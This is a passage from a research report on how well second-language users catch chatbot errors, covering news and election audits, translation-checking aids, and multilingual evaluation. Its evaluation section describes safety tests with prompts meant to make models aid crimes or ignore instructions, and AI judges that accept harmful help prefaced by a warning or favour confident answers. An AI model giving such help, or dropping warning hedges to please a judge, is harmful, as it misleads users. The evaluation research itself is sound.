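In Biswas and Lin's data, users' questioning of answers was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Users questioned answers more often when they asked for technical help or information than when they asked for help with writing. The data can't show whether the same people are sceptical in every conversation.

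The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that how often people check a chatbot's answers depends largely on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Except among people with little trust in chatbots, participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to open a website. But participants did not direct their checks at the answers that were wrong.

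People who trusted chatbots did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who felt familiar with the topic also did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Participants rated their own familiarity, so this doesn't mean that knowledge is useless for catching errors. A vague sense of having heard something before can make a false answer more convincing.

Language could affect how much users check answers by shaping these attitudes. A Vietnamese speaker who has seen a chatbot misread her questions may expect it to have trouble with the next one, and so check the answer. Another user may trust the chatbot because it helps her with English every day, and so check nothing. An average for second-language users would hide this difference, just as the average for all 199 participants hides the split between those who always checked and those who never did.

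People probably check chatbot answers less often in everyday use than in the experiment, where participants had a search button beside each answer and earned a bonus for being right. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

Chatbots also often give users no link to follow. In Biswas and Lin's data, 31.9% of answers appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller. In a small check, the software that searched for appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time, which would reduce the first figure to about 21%. The second figure may be too low because the saved conversations don't preserve everything users saw. For example, only 0.5% of Perplexity's saved answers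 contain a web address, although Perplexity normally displays its sources.

Chatbots mention an authority much more often than they link to one. This could be a particular problem for language learners, because a phrase like "according to official guidance" is reassuring and easy to understand, but finding that guidance without a link takes much more English than following a link.

### News answers in 14 languages

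*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large audit of chatbots in different languages by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. They recruited 22 organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, these organisations put the same 30 news questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Most translated the questions into their own languages. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

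The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. An accuracy error counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other chatbots, mainly because it often gave no sources or sources that didn't support its claims.

The Finnish broadcaster tested two languages, so there were 23 sets of answers. The table shows the share of answers with significant problems overall and in the lowest and highest sets.

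| Problem | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Sources | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

Each set contained only about 120 answers, so some variation is due to chance. If the true rate of significant inaccuracy were 20% everywhere, the rates in the 23 sets would probably range from about 13% to 27%. The actual range of 8% to 40% is too wide for chance alone.

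Language is only one possible cause. Each question asked the chatbot to use a particular organisation's own reporting where possible, so the results may also reflect differences in how much the organisations publish online and how easily chatbots can read their websites. Some organisations' journalists may also have judged answers more strictly than others, despite shared instructions and checks. According to the report, the study was not designed to compare languages or countries.

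The data could still help separate these causes. Fourteen of the 23 sets share a language with at least one other set: four are in English, three each in French and German, and two each in Dutch and Swedish. If the three German sets differ from one another as much as they differ from the Georgian set, the broadcasters and their journalists probably account for most of the variation. If sets in the same language are similar, language or something related to it is a more likely cause.

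The EBU (2025) went further than the report in its press release, writing that the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The results support a weaker claim, that chatbots made many serious errors in every language tested. A Lithuanian reader could still face twice as many errors as a Dutch one. The claim about AI assistants contradicts the report's own figures, in which Gemini had twice as many answers with significant problems as any other chatbot.

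In the report, ChatGPT told the French-language Canadian broadcaster that Donald Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Dutch-language Belgian one that the main target was the European Union. This difference may have nothing to do with language, because these are different chatbots and each had instructions to use a different broadcaster's reporting. If chatbots do regularly adapt their facts to the audience's language, a reader who uses only one language would have no chance to notice.

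All four chatbots have changed since the audit, so their current error rates probably differ, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in July 2026. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. These readers may need more than correct facts. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but lend support to conspiracy theories because they fail on context and judgement.

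### Whether the reader can open and read the sources

A reader who doubts a news answer may want to read the article behind it. The EBU's testers searched 3,062 answers for web links and found that English answers were significantly more likely to include at least one than answers in other languages. The report suggests that chatbots may find English pages more easily because their training data contain so much English. The testers checked only whether a link was present, so this result doesn't show whether the linked pages supported the answers.

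A link also helps only if the reader understands the page it leads to. The Georgian broadcaster reported that most answers relied on widely available English summaries, even though it had asked for its own Georgian reporting. A Georgian speaker with little English could easily read such an answer but could not check it against its source. She would be in a similar position to the museum visitors who knew no Spanish, although they had the right text in front of them.

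A Georgian speaker with intermediate English can read a chatbot's answer well if she asks in Georgian, but she may struggle to read its sources. Asking in English gives her a better chance of getting a link, but then both the answer and the source are in her weaker language. Judged by the number of links, the English answer would look easier to check, but whether it is depends on how good her English is.

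The Georgian report is one organisation's impression, and the EBU did not count how many of the linked pages were in each language. Researchers could easily count them by using software to identify the language of every page a chatbot cites, then compare it with the language of the question.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

Before the US election in November 2024, Factchequeado (2024), a Spanish-language fact-checking organisation, worked with the news outlet Proof News and researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study to test five AI models. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Mixtral the same 25 questions about the election in English and Spanish. Fortune (2024) reported that 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones contained inaccurate information.

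If each model answered each question once, there were 125 answers in each language, of which about 65 were wrong in Spanish and 54 in English. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Comparing the Spanish and English answers to each question could give a clearer result, since some questions are harder than others in any language.

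According to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, the gap between Spanish and English error rates was widest for Mixtral, Llama and Claude, and fairly small for GPT-4 and Gemini. Llama 3 was wrong nearly two thirds of the time in Spanish and about half the time in English, but with 25 questions that is a difference of only about four errors.

The testers marked an answer as inaccurate if it contained false information or a broken link. A voter who clicks on a broken link discovers the problem at once, but gets no such warning from a false statement about who can vote. If the Spanish answers contained more broken links, part of the gap would come from errors that are easy to notice. Some answers gave information about foreign elections, and many voters would notice that too.

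Google did not respond to requests for comment on the test, according to The Star's *Voting rights groups worry AI models are generating inaccurate and misleading responses* (2024). A Latino voting campaigner quoted in the article advised voters to compare information from several credible organisations. This is sensible advice, but following it takes more work for someone who can't easily read sources in English.

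The researchers questioned the models through testing software. Voters who used a chatbot's own website or app may have received different answers, for example if it had extra safeguards for election questions. If those safeguards worked better in English than in Spanish, the test could also have misjudged the gap between the languages.

Two years later, at the start of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

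### Wrong answers, believed answers and injuries

An audit counts wrong answers that voters may never have seen. To find out whether people believe such answers, researchers have to show them to people. To document harm, someone has to trace a loss, such as a missed deadline or a rejected application, to a particular answer.

A group that receives more wrong answers doesn't always believe more of them. If Spanish speakers received wrong answers 52% of the time and believed half of them, while English speakers received wrong answers 43% of the time and believed 60% of them, both groups would believe errors in about 26% of all their answers. Doubting more answers could protect the Spanish speakers, though they might also reject more correct ones. If they believed 60% of their wrong answers, the figure would rise to 31%. The 2024 test can't distinguish between these cases because it had no users.

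In BBC research cited in the EBU report, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. But people who say this may still reject an answer that looks wrong to them, and language groups may differ in ways that a national average doesn't show.

Research on social media has come closer to measuring how beliefs differ by language. Latinos in the United States who relied on Spanish-language social media for news were 11 to 20 percentage points more likely to believe false political stories than those who used English-language content, according to UC San Diego's *Spanish-Language Social Media Increases Latinos' Vulnerability to Misinformation*. The Spanish-language group may have seen more false stories, had fewer other sources to compare them with, or differed in age, schooling or political interest. The result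 shows that beliefs can differ between language groups, but not how well people judge chatbot answers, which users request and which often concern practical matters.

Lists of AI incidents can blur the difference between an error and actual harm. The AI Incident Database's entry for the 2024 election test lists Spanish-speaking American voters, the US electorate and democracy among the parties allegedly harmed. The errors could have harmed these groups and institutions, but the entry does not list any individual who lost a vote. Counting such entries by language would mostly show which languages auditors had chosen to test.

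Machine translation has caused documented harm, such as the arrest of a Palestinian man over his "good morning" post and the errors in a Brazilian asylum seeker's court form. In both cases, the readers apparently didn't check the translation against the original, and they did not use the language of the person at risk. An audit of chatbot users would miss harms like these, because the person harmed was not the one reading the output.

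Such cases show how a language barrier can let an error cause injury, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many people in each language group used the system, how many received wrong answers and how many were harmed as a result. None of these studies, audits or incident reports provides those figures, so none shows that chatbots' errors have harmed one language group more than another.

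Injuries may also be more common than the small number of documented cases suggests. If a person applies for citizenship too early on a chatbot's advice, the department refuses her application and has no reason to ask where she got her information. She may never learn that the chatbot was wrong, or may assume that she misread it. If she works out what happened, she still has to complain in English.

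## Trials of tools that help people check text they cannot fully judge

Xiao and colleagues found that museum visitors who knew no Spanish lacked a good strategy for judging translations from it. Software can give such readers some evidence for judging a text, for example by translating it back into a language they know. In trials, some of these aids helped people catch more errors, while others mainly raised their confidence. Most of the trials concern translations rather than chatbot answers.

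### How the aids work

Suppose an English speaker wants to pass on the advice "Stay at home if you have mild symptoms" to a neighbour who reads only Spanish, and the machine translation says "severe" instead of "mild". The table shows how each aid could reveal the error.

| Aid | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Quality score | "The translation preserves only some of the meaning" |
| Highlights | The Spanish word for "severe", marked as a critical error |
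| Back-translation | "Stay at home if you have severe symptoms" |
| Question table | "Who should stay at home?", answered "people with mild symptoms" from the original and "people with severe symptoms" from the translation |
| Explanation | "The translation says 'severe' where the original says 'mild'" |

Quality scores and highlights come from models that compare the original with the translation. To make a question table, a language model lists the facts in the original and writes a question about each. It then answers the questions from the original and again from the back-translation, and the table marks answers that differ.

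A user who can't read the translation has to take a score, a highlight or an explanation on trust. A back-translation or a question table gives her two pieces of English to compare, but the second translation may add an error of its own or hide a problem by turning a clumsy phrase into good English.

A tool could also help someone reading a chatbot's answer in a second language by explaining it in simpler words or in their first language.

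### Doctors deciding whether to hand out a translation

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested a quality score and back-translation with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors read 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. For each translation, they decided whether to give it to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without help, then again with either a quality score expressed in words (30 doctors) or a back-translation (35 doctors). Bilingual doctors had judged 15 of the translations accurate and 13 inaccurate.

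The main measure, confidence-weighted accuracy, rewards people for being sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong:

score for a right decision = confidence / 5

score for a wrong decision = −(confidence / 5)

A wrong decision loses a full point at a confidence of 5 but only 0.2 points at a confidence of 1. The average, as a percentage, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality score but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

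But back-translation did much better on dangerous errors. The table shows the share of doctors who made the right decision about some of the riskier translations.

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
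| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Do not drink or drive while taking this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

One reason is that the score was sometimes wrong. Nine translations carried at least a moderate risk to the patient, and the software labelled two of them as consistent with the original.

Doctors with the score did better on accurate translations, and doctors with back-translations did better on inaccurate ones. A back-translation from Chinese often reads oddly even when the Chinese is fine, so the second group may simply have become more suspicious and rejected more translations of both kinds. This change in response bias would explain why their overall performance hardly improved.

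Doctors' suspicion of translations is useful when an error could kill someone, but if a doctor withholds a good translation, the patient goes home without written instructions she can read. False alarms would also matter more in everyday use than in the trial, where about a third of the translations were risky. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study of discharge instructions in which 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese, and 2% of those it translated into Spanish, risked significant harm.

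### Sharing health advice in Spanish

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared four aids in a trial with 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined having a Spanish-speaking neighbour during the COVID-19 pandemic and read 20 pieces of official advice with Spanish translations. They decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review, first without help and then with one of the aids. Bilingual annotators had judged half the translations safe. The researchers had planted a critical error, such as a changed or missing fact, in nearly all the others.

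The table gives results before and after people saw the aid, calculated here from the paper's counts of how decisions changed. A sensitivity (d′) of zero means people did no better than guessing.

| Aid | Bad translations caught | Good translations accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 47% → 54% | 73% → 75% | 0.5 → 0.8 |
| Explanation | 53% → 68% | 73% → 69% | 0.7 → 1.0 |
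| Back-translation | 51% → 62% | 69% → 81% | 0.5 → 1.2 |
| Question table | 54% → 69% | 78% → 85% | 0.9 → 1.5 |

Back-translations and question tables helped people catch more bad translations and accept more good ones. Explanations written by a Llama model helped people catch about as many additional errors as question tables did, but also led them to reject slightly more good translations. Even with a question table, people missed nearly a third of the bad translations.

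People who used question tables made the right decision 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for those who used back-translation. Ki and colleagues therefore conclude that question tables worked best, but the difference was not significant, and the question-table group had also been more accurate before it got any help. Both groups improved by about 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for the explanation group and 5 for the highlights group. The highlights group's gain was not significant.

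The researchers measured appropriate reliance by confidence-weighted accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1. It rose from 0.28 to 0.49 with question tables, from 0.19 to 0.39 with back-translation, from 0.23 to 0.35 with explanations and from 0.16 to 0.24 with highlights. People abandoned a correct decision after seeing the aid in 13% of decisions with explanations and 10% with highlights, but in only 7% to 8% with question tables or back-translation.

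No group made its decisions twice without an aid, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. A second look wouldn't explain why some aids helped more than others, but those differences are uncertain because each group had only 18 people.

Back-translation seems to have reduced false alarms in this trial, whereas it may have increased them among the doctors. Spanish-English translation is probably good enough that the English usually came back intact. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot in a back-translation because most of them plainly changed a fact.

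### Highlights that users follow without judging

In the trial by Ki and colleagues, the highlights appeared on Spanish words that participants couldn't read. One participant complained that the highlights would help only "people who already know Spanish". Han and colleagues tested highlights on English text in their experiment with spoken French, in which participants lost points for replacing a sentence with a professional translation. They gave 15 people no aid, 15 a written transcript of the French and 15 an English translation with likely errors highlighted.

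The highlights led to the highest share of right answers (70%, compared with 65% without an aid) but the lowest average score (38.5 points, compared with 46.9). People tended to replace whatever the software had highlighted, including sentences that didn't need replacing. The highlights were better than a real product could offer, because the software that made them worked from a correct transcript of the recording.

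Transcripts gave people more material to judge for themselves, but only if they could read it. Among people with intermediate French, the average score was 56.7 with transcripts and 30.0 without. With transcripts, people with basic French scored slightly lower and fluent speakers scored much lower, perhaps because the fluent speakers read the faulty transcript instead of listening to the recording. Each average comes from only four to six people, so these results suggest where transcripts might help but don't establish it.

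### Simpler wording and explanations of slang

An aid for second-language readers may have to explain a text in that second language. Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, tested such aids with 234 people who spoke English as a second language and grew up speaking Spanish, German or Chinese. Each participant saw eight new slang expressions, such as "brain rot", in social media posts. They received no help, a page from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, or one of three aids written by GPT-4.1: a dictionary-style definition, a rewrite of the post in plain English, or an explanation of how people use the expression. They then wrote a message to an imaginary friend using the expression, and native speakers rated the messages from 1 to 10.

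The plain-English rewrite made participants more confident than no help did, and they found it more helpful than others found the definition. But their messages were not reliably better. Native speakers rated how appropriately participants used the expression, and the average was 6.4 with no help, 7.1 with the rewrite, 7.3 with the dictionary page and 7.4 with the explanation. Only the last two were significantly better than no help. The rewrite may still have had a small benefit that the study could not confirm.

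Readers can learn from a rewrite what one post means, but not how to use the expression elsewhere. The rewrite may therefore have helped the participants understand the post, as they believed, even if they were mistaken in thinking that they could now use the slang.

The participants also rated whether an expression fitted the context in two messages written by others, a task closer to catching errors. Their ratings differed from native speakers' ratings by an average of 2.2 points, and no aid significantly reduced this difference.

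Some of the AI's help was wrong. To "reheat nachos" is to produce a lesser version of an earlier song or album, but GPT-4.1's definition was about warming up food. One participant then wrote a message about a pizza that seemed to have been in the oven twice, and native speakers gave it the lowest ratings. Another participant wrote, "I cannot judge whether it is correct", about help with an entirely new term. The researchers had deliberately chosen some expressions that the AI got wrong, so such errors would be less common in normal use.

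Simpler text helps people understand. In a randomised study by Google, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people answered questions about difficult texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Those who read a version simplified by AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher. If the mental-load account is correct, easier reading might also leave more attention for spotting errors, but the study didn't test this. Simplifying a text can also remove important detail. An aid that changed "five years of reckonable residence" to "five years living in Ireland" would recreate Tara's mistake.

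### Why users' ratings can't show that an aid works

In several studies, including the slang study, people's opinions of an aid were a poor guide to its effects. An early one, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), found that people writing messages for translation into a language they didn't know became more confident when they saw a back-translation, but the translations were no better.

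The doctors had more confidence in the quality score (2.6 out of 5) than in Google Translate with back-translation (1.6), though those who saw back-translations caught far more of the dangerous errors. Ratings might also lead people who share health advice to choose the wrong aid. In the trial with this group, participants rated explanations, back-translations and question tables equally helpful (4.39 out of 5), but back-translations and question tables improved their accuracy nearly twice as much as explanations did.

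People who need an aid to check text generally cannot tell when the aid is right. Unless someone later shows them the correct answers, their ratings of its reliability can reflect only how easy it was to use and how confident it made them feel. A clear but false explanation can score well on both. By contrast, an aid that works by exposing problems may make people trust the whole system less.

Lower trust doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a chatbot's answers about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the chatbot less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a modest change. Still, a developer who measured only trust would have concluded that the interface made people more careful.

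### Translations into the user's first language

*How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* is the closest test of help in the user's first language. Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) watched 22 Korean students with elementary to upper-intermediate English write emails with a tool that suggested new wordings. For each suggestion, students could see a quality score, a Korean translation, an explanation of its tone, example sentences and the frequency of particular words.

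Students used at least one aid in three quarters of cases, and those with weaker English used more of them. The Korean translation, among the most popular aids, let students check that a suggestion still said what they meant. Second-language readers of a chatbot's answer would need a similar check of meaning. But ten students assumed that awkward Korean meant awkward English. That assumption is unreliable, because the translator can make good English sound odd or bad English sound natural.

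The quality score was also easy to misread. Software calculated it from how well a suggestion kept the original meaning and how much it changed the wording, but one student took it as a sign of "correctness" and kept asking for new versions, often until the score passed 90. The students reported more confidence, but the study can't show that they chose better sentences, because it compared 100 sentences written with the aids to only 12 written without them.

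Switching to the user's first language carries another risk for factual questions. According to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a chatbot that uses a question's language as a clue to the country can give coherent answers about the wrong country's rules. A Brazilian in Dublin who asks in Portuguese about an Irish residence rule could receive advice that applies in Brazil. An aid should therefore translate the existing answer or keep the country fixed, rather than just ask the question again in the new language.

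### Adapting the aids to chatbot answers

No known trial has given second-language users chatbot answers in two languages, explanations in their first language, or reminders to check, and then counted the errors they caught, though medical researchers may have run one. The translation trials suggest which designs are worth testing, but their results don't apply directly to chatbots because a chatbot's answer usually has no original to compare it with.

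Showing Tara's answer in both English and Portuguese would help a user who had misread the English. But it wouldn't reveal that the answer is false, because the translation would repeat the claim that any five years of legal residence are enough. Two matching versions might make the claim more convincing. Asking the chatbot the question separately in each language could reveal an error if the answers disagreed, but the chatbot might make the same mistake in both.

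A question table could be more useful if it compared the chatbot's answer with an official source. The answer to "Do years on a student permission count?" is no in the citizenship guide, but Tara's sentence implies yes. The software would have to write its questions from the guide, since questions based only on Tara's sentence would not mention student permissions. It would also have to find the right guide and interpret it correctly, and its mistakes could mislead the user.

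A reminder to check is easier to provide but gives the user no evidence about whether an answer is right. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. A reminder under every answer might make people check more often without directing them to the errors.

### Low-resource languages and the user's time

The trials in this section used Spanish, Chinese, French, German and Korean, all of which have plenty of digital text. Mehandru and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for languages with less training data. Back-translation is especially vulnerable because the software must translate both into and out of the weaker language. Suppose software translates 95% of sentences correctly in each direction for one language and 80% for another, and that errors in the two directions are independent. Out of 100 sentences, the first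 language would have 5 mistranslations and about 5 false alarms, meaning correct translations that came back wrong. The second would have 20 mistranslations and 16 false alarms. Users of the second language need the aid most, but nearly half the problems they saw in the back-translations could be false alarms.

The aids also take time to produce and read. In the trial by Ki and colleagues, a question table took nearly three times as long to generate as a back-translation, although newer models are probably faster. In the slang study, the dictionary pages averaged 412 words and the AI's explanations 95, yet the explanations helped at least as much. A person with basic English might need several minutes to read a dictionary page that long.

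If a question table takes 15 seconds to read, reading the tables for 1,000 translated sentences would take just over four hours. If 50 of those sentences contained a serious error, the user would catch about 7 more errors at the rates in the health-advice trial, or one for every 33 minutes of reading. She would also wrongly reject about 70 fewer good translations, which would save time for whoever reviews them. The extra reading may be worthwhile for medical instructions but not for a restaurant menu.

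## How evaluations can measure differences between language groups

Developers and governments already test models in many languages, but they mostly score what the model writes. To find out whether one language group misses more errors than another, they would also have to test how well readers in each group catch them.

### What developers report

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies made a voluntary promise to support "multilingual and contextual evaluations", according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, want companies to publish detailed results and let local experts help design the tests. They point out that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a health test translated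 from English may not cover its symptoms.

An average over many languages can rise while one of them gets worse. In Anthropic's results on the translated exam, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.4 points higher than Claude Fable 5 across 42 languages. The average would rise by the same amount if 41 languages each gained 0.6 points and the other lost nearly 8. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, an industry guide to testing for weapons and hacking risks, advises developers to report results for each language, along with how much the raters disagreed. The same advice would suit tests of factual accuracy.

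### The government institutes' joint tests

An international network of government AI institutes has run two joint tests in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The test dates from February 2025, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), and both models are now old.

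The institutes tested safeguards rather than factual accuracy. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of which tried to get a model to help with a crime, reveal private information or ignore its instructions. Singapore's institute ran the prompts, and people from the participating institutes marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable. On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Results tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English.

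A third model also judged the responses. The table shows how often it disagreed with the human label.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The judge disagreed with people more in Japanese than in Swahili, which has less text, so the amount of text in a language does not by itself explain the disagreement. The judge's most common error was accepting responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted the response because it contained a warning, but the human annotator did not accept it.

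These percentages look low partly because most responses were acceptable. Averaged over both models, people accepted about 79% of responses, so a judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with them 21% of the time. If the Japanese responses were typical, the real judge did barely better. Annotators also sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same item again, and most languages had so few annotators that strict ones may account for some of the disagreement.

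The second test used agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one AI judge's judgments differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another's in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

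Agents' actions are harder to judge than written replies, which probably explains much of the increase. After feedback on the first test, the institutes also stopped showing the judges' verdicts on the sheet where annotators entered their own. If seeing those verdicts influenced annotators, the first test's figures understate the disagreement.

With only 156 tasks per model in each language, a success rate of 40% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction. Seah and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between languages.

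The people who speak a language don't always decide what a test in that language measures. In the first test, Kenya's representatives annotated the Swahili responses and wrote the analysis but did not choose the models or define the measures, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In the second, Kenya contributed ten tasks of its own about fraud.

### Why AI judges don't settle the matter

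A judge that is more lenient in one language can hide a real gap in accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 80% in Telugu. The judge accepts every right answer, but it also accepts 10% of the wrong answers in English and 50% of those in Telugu. The measured scores will be 91% and 90%, so a gap of 10 percentage points will appear to be only 1.

Models can overlook mistakes that an educated native speaker would catch. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages contained errors. Professional linguists wrote 100 sentences in each language, half of them ungrammatical. One Khmer sentence used the wrong counting word for clothes, a little like "two loaves of clothes" in English.

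The best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that flagged 25 of 50 faulty sentences and 8 of 50 correct ones would get about that score. The models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected correct ones, so they resembled a reader with low sensitivity who is also too trusting.

The linguists made the test hard by keeping only sentences that had fooled at least two of five models, so the models would catch a much larger share of ordinary mistakes. Each language also had its own sentences, so the scores can't show whether models know Khmer grammar better than Finnish grammar. A judge that misses a wrong counting word may still be able to check a date or a fee, so the result matters most for judges that rate how well an answer reads.

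AI judges did better when comparing two English texts. In another part of the benchmark, models translated English sentences into other languages and back, and three AI judges rated how much of the meaning was preserved. Their average rating correlated at 0.78 with the average rating from three professional annotators. The judges agreed with one another more than the annotators did (0.82 compared with 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement), but judges that miss the same errors will also agree with one another.

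An answer's wording can sway a judge too. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half the answers were hedged with phrases such as "I think". When the judge saw one answer at a time with the correct answer for reference, it was 99.8% accurate whether or not the answer was hedged. When it compared two correct answers that differed only in wording, it chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and rated the other four as ties.

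The judge preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one in only 2 of 1,280 comparisons. But developers often train chatbots on comparisons between answers, and if they used a judge like this one, a chatbot could learn to leave out even hedges that would have warned the reader.

In a small pilot, the judge accepted 95% of the correct confident answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik found that unnatural Hindi phrasing explained at least part of the gap, which disappeared after they rewrote the templates and enlarged the test. Researchers who compare languages can easily mistake the effect of a bad translation for a bias.

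Human ratings of a random sample can correct a judge's average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking judges against people and mentions a technique called prediction-powered inference. Its simplest form is:

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (human score on sample − judge's score on sample)

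Suppose an automated judge accepts 90% of 5,000 Telugu answers. In a random sample of those answers, the judge also accepts 90%, but people accept only 80%. The corrected score is 90 + (80 − 90) = 80%. Because the judge's leniency differs between languages, each language needs its own sample rated by people.

Even a perfect judge would not show whether readers noticed the errors, and the network's guide does not cover studies of AI's effect on users.

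### Errors that nobody reports

Developers also learn about errors from complaints, users' ratings and paid reviewers. All three depend on someone noticing the error. A user who believes a wrong answer won't complain about it and may even rate it highly.

Suppose native speakers and second-language users each receive 1,000 wrong answers in English. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Errors noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
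|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Second-language users | 400 | 2% | 8 |

A developer who counted complaints would conclude that the chatbot worked better for second-language users. Even if these users had received twice as many wrong answers as native speakers, they would have sent only 16 reports.

In Li and colleagues' experiment with a statistics chatbot, non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, which is some evidence of a difference between language groups. A developer would not learn about the errors from these users, whether they missed them or noticed them and didn't report them.

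Paid annotators who know the language and the subject can find errors that users miss. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between answers and to test its models' safety. The Fable 5.1 system card describes their pay and working conditions but not their languages. M-GATE's linguists were native or near-native speakers with at least five years of professional experience.

Knowing the language may not be enough to assess a chatbot's responses. In the institutes' first test, the translators wrote the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but the annotators assessed the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This mismatch made some of the prompts invalid as tests.

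To find unreported errors, a developer could ask a random sample of consenting users about their first language and have qualified people check their conversations. Comparing the errors found with the errors reported would show how much each group underreports. In the example, native speakers report one error in 50 and second-language users report one in 125, so each report from a second-language user represents 2.5 times as many errors as a report from a native speaker.

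### A test of readers

Checking users' conversations with a chatbot shows which errors they received, but not which ones they noticed without saying so. To measure that, researchers need an experiment in which they know which answers are wrong, vary the language of the answers and test how well each participant knows that language.

A study of English and Portuguese, for example, could recruit native Portuguese speakers whose English ranges from elementary to near-native, and native English speakers with a similar range of Portuguese. The researchers would measure proficiency with a test, because people may misjudge their own level. They would prepare a right and a wrong answer to each question in both languages. Each participant would see every question once, in one of these four versions, chosen at random.

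The wrong answers should come from real chatbots and include missing conditions, such as Tara's missing "reckonable", as well as false statements. Native speakers should check that the two language versions are equally clear. About four in five answers should be right, because people become unusually suspicious when half of what they read is false. The researchers would then record four things:

| Measure | What to record |
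|---|---|
| Detection | How many wrong answers the participant rejects, and whether she can identify the mistake |
| False alarms | How many right answers she rejects |
| Checking | Whether she opens another source, and in which language |
| Final decision | What she would do, such as apply for citizenship now or wait |

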